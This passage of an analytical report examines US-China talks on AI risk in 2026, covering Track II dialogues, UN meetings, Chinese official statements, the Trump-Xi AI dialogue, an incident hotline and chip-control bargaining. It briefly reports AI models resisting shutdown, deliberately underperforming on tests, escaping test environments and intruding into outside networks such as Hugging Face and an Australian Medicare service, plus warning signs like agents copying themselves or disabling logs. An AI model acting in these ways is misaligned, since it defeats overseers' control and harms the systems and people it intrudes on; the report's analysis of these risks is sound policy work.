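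In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries hold unofficial talks to prepare for or supplement talks between governments. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), American participant R. David Edelman says the dialogue depends on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Experts can try out an idea that would be risky for a diplomat to raise, because both governments can deny a connection with it. Serving officials also seldom have time to develop such ideas. Edelman's colleague Ryan Hass says several meetings can pass without apparent progress before one achieves a lot.

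Three Americans made a shorter visit in April 2026. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their six days in Shanghai and Beijing, about two weeks before President Trump was due in China to meet Xi Jinping. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who worked on cybersecurity at the White House, Mark Beall led AI strategy at a Pentagon AI centre, and Karson Elmgren researches China and once worked at OpenAI. They spoke at a conference in each city and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

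All three talked about loss of control, but each made a different kind of argument. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue that people should show restraint and act as stewards. Elmgren described technical ways developers could govern AI systems from within, such as using several layers of monitoring, studying what happens inside a model, and using AI to help people supervise other AI. Kelly's argument was operational. Intelligence agencies decide in advance which events would precede a crisis, then watch for them. An agency worried about an invasion might look for field hospitals near a border, while one worried about loss of control might look for AI agents that copy themselves to outside computers or switch off their own logs.

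The combination is clever because officials can doubt a warning for different reasons. An official who suspects that AI safety is a Western concern may be reassured to hear it in Confucian terms. One who accepts the danger but thinks nothing can be done about it needs Elmgren's argument, much as frightening health messages work better when they include a remedy. Kelly's argument gives a ministry something to do even if its leaders think loss of control is unlikely. None of the three requires telling Chinese leaders how powerful superintelligence would make them, so the visitors were less likely to encourage the race they wanted to prevent.

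The trip's effect is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues say they learned that there is a basis for structured dialogue, but they don't name the people they met or report what those people said. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in May to new official talks on AI, and that in September their governments proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. The proposal resembles Kelly's warning signs, so the trip may have helped. But the timing may be a coincidence, because AI was already on the summit's agenda and a group of American senators and representatives was preparing to visit the same cities.

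### The United Nations and poorer countries

Most governments have no advanced AI companies to restrain. The first meeting on AI with all 193 UN members took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and companies, academics and campaign groups also took part. Six months of consultations before the meeting produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

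A government that ranked capacity-building first may still care about safety and have ranked it second. Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but poorer countries make up most of the UN's membership and have good reason to want more capacity. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

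A minister in Ghana who hears a warning about superintelligence may therefore feel as helpless as the Minnesota truck driver, because neither can pause a training run in California. The warning may also sound like a request to do without a technology that rich countries already have.

The most obvious way to make the warning useful to a government is to help it build skills that also improve safety. Ghana could train people to test AI systems before hospitals and banks use them, repair software quickly after an AI-enabled attack, and report incidents to other countries. Its diplomats could then bring their own experts to negotiations on red lines. Edelman heard in Geneva that countries with few resources feel they are "receivers, not givers" of the rules for AI. They are more likely to support rules they helped write. But testers in Accra would not prevent a loss of control in a foreign laboratory,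 so a campaigner who fears that most would still need Ghana's vote on an international agreement and should ask for it openly.

Warnings about AI also have to compete with offers to help countries use it. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes as an initiative to provide poorer countries with infrastructure and capacity. Some participants in the July experts' meeting thought the organization was mostly for show, and said that China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models. The Singapore Consensus treats these models as a serious danger because people can remove their safeguards fairly easily. But they are also the models that many poorer countries can afford, so campaigners who warn against them are asking those countries to give up the AI they have.

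The UN may not be the place to resolve this. Some participants saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence global AI rules, while others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Preaching to the convinced, and other suspicions

Critics of such talks can point out that the same people are involved in many of these efforts. All four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Elmgren contributed to the Singapore Consensus. When these documents agree, it is partly because the same people worked on them. An official who distrusts Bengio therefore has less independent confirmation than the number of documents suggests.

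The organisers can reply that the attendees are messengers, and that the intended audience is the officials they talk to afterwards. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the five statements. Signatories in Beijing also included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and a research head at ByteDance, and the red lines would have restrained both companies. The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that an official who was not already worried changed position after hearing from one of these messengers. Von Hippel tells a story of that kind about missile defence. The closest evidence for AI is that the reports' categories appear in Chinese law, which shows that officials used the reports but not that the reports alarmed them.

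Each side may suspect the other of using safety talks for purposes other than safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defend the official talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it may also make people in Beijing distrust the talks. They may also notice that Kelly is a former FBI agent and that he and his companions say they "made the American case". Americans may suspect that China wants to appear responsible while it catches up, or to use friendly talks to argue against export controls.

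Edelman answers that neither side has to trust the other's motives. If a terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen, both countries would want to prevent it, even if each also hopes to learn something about its rival. This argument is convincing for dangers that threaten both sides equally, but less so for superintelligence, which each side may still hope to control.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing who is ahead can make competitors less careful. If that holds in practice, experts in these talks would take less risk by comparing how each country shuts down an escaped system than by comparing the strength of their best models.

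## What have China and the United States said and agreed about AI danger?

China's leaders have said publicly that people must not lose control of AI. In September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. They planned another round of talks for November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that they had happened.

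### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and Soares lead, has compiled a useful memo of encouraging Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated in October), with quotations and footnotes. MIRI has a strong interest in these statements because it wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would achieve little without China, so MIRI needs to convince Americans that China might join one.

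Several Chinese officials have talked about loss of control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

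TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, gave the most specific warning in a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document published in September 2026. The committee sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and recommends watching whether this could outpace people's ability to predict and control it. It also discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment.

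None of the officials in the memo mentions extinction, but some of the scientists do. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed both of that year's open letters on AI risk. Andrew Yao, a co-founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and spoke of "existential risks". Both help lead China's AI safety institute, but they don't speak for the government.

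MIRI sometimes overstates what a quotation shows. The July version of the memo introduced Xi's remark as a warning that AI could escape human control, a description that MIRI dropped in October. Xi's call for measures against loss of control implies that he thinks it is possible, but not that he thinks it is likely. MIRI also writes that Zeng, Yao and their colleague Xue Lan have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the only remark it quotes from Xue is a complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented.

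MIRI undersells its evidence when it quotes a bland passage about human-centred AI from the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and other countries signed at the 2023 summit in Britain. The same declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China's signature on that warning is better evidence of its official position than any scientist's statement.

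The officials in the memo ask for rules, a global framework and an international institution, but none asks for a halt. A government can want all three and still want its own companies to build the most powerful AI in the world. The translations can also mislead, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of hackers or forbidden political content, and "human control" can include control by the state. TC260's framework is harder to read this way, because a model that resists shutdown is a problem for any government.

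### What China gains by saying it

A sceptic would say that China gives up nothing by making such statements and that they help its diplomacy. MIRI quotes the support for an international institution in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but omits the document's opposition to technological monopolies and to coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, which is plainly a complaint about American chip controls. MIRI also omits Zhang's accusation, in his speech about the wild horse, that some developed countries obstruct other countries' technology to preserve their own dominance.

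China was still linking the two subjects in 2026. Xi told Trump at the White House in September that their countries should each play to their strengths "instead of guarding against each other", according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). A week later, a commentary on a Chinese state news site, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), used the same phrase to attack technology and trade barriers. The commentator praised the new AI dialogue and argued that these barriers leave less room for cooperation. The commentator listed disinformation, leaks of personal data, discrimination and misuse as the spreading risks of AI, but not loss of control, though he or she ended by insisting that people must control AI.

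Talking about safety also helps China present itself as the responsible power. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, said the UN should be the main channel. Many poorer countries also prefer the UN, because they have a vote there. When China calls for global rules and the United States declines, China gains some goodwill without having to restrain any companies.

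None of this shows that the warnings are insincere. A leader who feared losing control of AI would still want better chips, just as Dario Amodei both warns of catastrophe and wants tighter export controls. How strongly a statement indicates real worry depends on how much more likely a worried government would be to make it than one that only wanted an advantage.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders are seriously worried. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that worried leaders would give a speech like Xi's, and an 80% chance that unworried leaders would. After hearing the speech, she should raise her estimate only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%.

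Now suppose that China stops one of its companies from releasing a powerful model because tests suggest that people could lose control of it. She would have put the chance of this at 20% if China's leaders were worried and 2% if they were not. Her estimate of the chance that they are worried should rise from 30% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.014), or 81%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one act that requires a sacrifice can be stronger evidence than a memo full of speeches.

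| What China might do | Why it would be costly |
|---|---|
| Block the release of a powerful Chinese model on safety grounds | A Chinese company loses customers, and the government admits that its AI is dangerous |
| Tell Washington about an accident with a Chinese model | A rival learns about a weakness |
| Let foreign experts check what its data centres are training | China gives up secrecy |
| Keep discussing safety after Washington tightens chip controls | China gives up a chance to punish Washington |

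The United States would have to pass similar tests to convince Beijing. OpenAI, not the American government, decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the dangers of advanced models, while the Chinese sent mainly diplomats, who objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

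When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they did agree that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, but the agreement was still useful because each leader had publicly told the other that he saw the same danger.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when relations were poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists hostile steps around the visit, including a memo in which Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Four days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

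Specialists were cautious about the new channels. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum, refers to the channels' "uncertain promise". An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the leaders with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Both judgements were reasonable in May, when the governments had agreed to talk but had not said what they would discuss.

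By July, according to Asia Times (2026), the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property were likely to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Intellectual property is an American commercial concern, closely related to the accusations of theft in the science adviser's memo, so the talks were not only about catastrophic risk.

### One agreement, two vocabularies

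The talks began in New York a few days before Xi's visit. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led them as part of a regular round of trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That claim covers only this mechanism, so it is consistent with the earlier meeting in Geneva.

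Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
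|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "round" in November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

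The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. This agreement does not appear in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), China's list of eight points of consensus. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)).

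The difference is mostly harmless, because both governments mean AI in general. But researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, and someone who knows only that sense could easily think Washington and Beijing had opened talks on the most extreme danger. A dialogue about "SI" could cover only chatbots and cyberattacks. Neither government's summary of the agreement mentions loss of control or extinction.

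The agreement's place in China's list also gives some idea of its importance. AI is the seventh of eight points, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo, while tariff cuts are in the fifth.

In person, Xi told Trump that people must keep control of AI and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity, Sputnik reports. Ten days earlier, he had called the warnings a hoax. He also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

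### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

The leaders were friendly in public. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and Trump told him that as long as the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought that progress was much easier on farm exports than on AI or chips, and that an easy deal could build trust for harder ones.

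The main result on AI concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. How much further is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later in the same interview of "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second. A person can also count as "involved" by approving a list of targets without having time to check it.

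It is uncertain whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month. The officials may have met quietly or missed the deadline.

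A third possibility is that the White House counts the Shenzhen meeting as the round. IANS had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant Trump and Xi's November meeting, and Bessent's speech supports this. The United States promised only an exchange, and a conversation between presidents would satisfy that. It fits the Chinese wording less well, since a "round" of dialogue suggests officials with an agenda. The leaders may clear this up in mid-December, when they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

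### A hotline without instructions

The incident channel is the most practical measure the governments have agreed on, and some commentators compare it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

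The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed on when to use it. Each would immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Such a rule is much harder to write for AI. An incident might begin when a model leaves its test environment, when it enters another company's computers, or only when those computers are in another country. If the threshold is too low, officials will learn to ignore the alerts, and if it is too high, the first alert may come too late.

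Suppose an AI agent that a Californian company is testing breaks into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American computers and suspect an attack by the US government. A call from Washington could prevent a dangerous reaction, but only if the company notices what its agent has done and tells the US government. The company might not notice in time. In July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Reporting is not guaranteed either, because Congress has not passed the bill that would require developers to report serious incidents.

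The investigators could also use the channel to ask whether the United States had caused the intrusion by accident. They would then have to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government that had attacked the hospital deliberately would also call it an accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

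A channel between two countries also does not help other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If a Chinese model caused a similar accident, China would have no duty to notify Australia.

Even a well-designed channel is useful only if both governments are willing to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The AI dialogue could also be suspended, especially since it began as part of the trade negotiations and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. However, those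 negotiations also give senior officials a reason to keep meeting, which the separate talks in Geneva did not.

### Trading chips for safety

China wants advanced chips, and many Americans want China to be more careful with AI. An obvious bargain would be for Washington to relax its export controls in return for a promise from Beijing to restrain Chinese developers.

The main objection is that the United States could not easily take the chips back if China broke its promise. Suppose the United States sells China a million advanced chips in return for a promise to test every powerful model for dangerous behaviour. Once the chips had arrived, China could stop testing, and it might be years before anyone found out. The chips would also let Chinese companies train more powerful models, increasing the danger that the promise was meant to reduce.

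Washington could protect itself by selling 100,000 chips at a time and releasing each batch only after inspectors had confirmed the tests. If China cheated after the first batch, it would keep those chips but lose the chance to buy the other 900,000. But China would have to let the inspectors in, and a government worried enough to do that might not need the chips as an incentive.

Another objection is that safety precautions protect China too. If American negotiators make concessions to get them, they encourage Beijing to treat precautions it should want anyway as a favour to the United States, and to hold out for larger concessions next time.

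Supporters of a bargain can reply that the chip controls are partly why China distrusts American warnings. When the country withholding chips from China also says that AI is too dangerous to rush, Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that both policies have the same purpose. The controls may also be losing their value in negotiations. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, which requires a licence, and Bessent says they have ordered very few because China is trying to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will soon have less to offer. But if Chinese companies don't want the H200, Washington would have to offer better chips, the ones American officials are least willing to sell.

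For now the American government is not offering this trade. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rules also cover data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not buy. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, so it was a bad moment for Trump to look lenient.

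Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway. This is slight evidence against the view that China discusses AI safety only to get chips, because a government that wanted only chips might have cancelled the meeting or at least refused to discuss AI. But Xi was hosting the whole summit and wanted lower tariffs, so he had other reasons to be polite.

Bessent wants to keep AI safety separate from competition. He said that human involvement in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition", and that America's technological lead is its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He is probably right about the military agreement, because neither country loses its lead by keeping a person in charge of its weapons. But an agreement to limit the training of powerful models would inevitably affect competition. The number of chips a country has largely determines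 how powerful a model it can train, so any such limit would also limit computing power.

### Could the talks do harm?

A more serious worry than failure is that the talks could leave both countries less safe than if they had never met. Few people object to the talks on the grounds that they will fail.

A dialogue with China may give a president an excuse to refuse AI rules at home. Trump turned down new guardrails during the same visit in which he agreed to the incident channel, but the dialogue can't have been his reason, since he had opposed such rules long before September.

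Each side may also mistake the other's interest in safety for weakness. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. An American who thinks China talks about safety only because it is behind is making the same mistake. If each side believes the other is slowing down out of weakness, the talks could encourage both to speed up.

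These dangers are real but modest, and without talks each government would have to guess what the other was doing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The law scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a useful test of both governments, because they could agree on testing methods without restraining anyone, but a shared list of duties would require each to impose obligations on its own companies.

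Most analysts expect less. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Did scientists' warnings bring this about?

The September agreements came two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which might suggest a connection. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that recent statements by the heads of AI companies "helped set the stage" for the summit. Several of those executives attended the state dinner for Xi, and some of them had briefed the UN Security Council the day before.

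The September alarm probably didn't play a large role, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI. That was two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and almost four months before Coxon resigned. Reports of the planned agenda appeared in July. At most, the alarm in September made it harder for either leader to leave Washington without something to announce.

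Incidents are a better explanation for the hotline. The May announcement covered only a dialogue. A channel for incidents was added in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had escaped from tests. Bessent concentrated on the channel in the talks just before the summit. A government can want a hotline in case an AI agent breaks into its computers, even if it doesn't believe AI could cause extinction.

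Trade probably explains the timing and the choice of negotiators. The leaders had arranged to meet several times in 2026 to settle a dispute over tariffs, and AI was an extra item on their agenda. If scientists had driven the process, science ministries or safety institutes would probably be in charge of it, not the Treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade.

Scientists may have had more influence on how officials understand the danger. Chinese and Western researchers had used Xi's term "loss of control" in joint statements since 2023, though he could have taken it from many other places. TC260's framework is stronger evidence because it covers models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities, which safety researchers had been testing for and publishing about. Someone on the committee had read their work and thought the Chinese authorities should take it seriously. But the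 framework is only guidance, so a Chinese company can ignore it without breaking the law.
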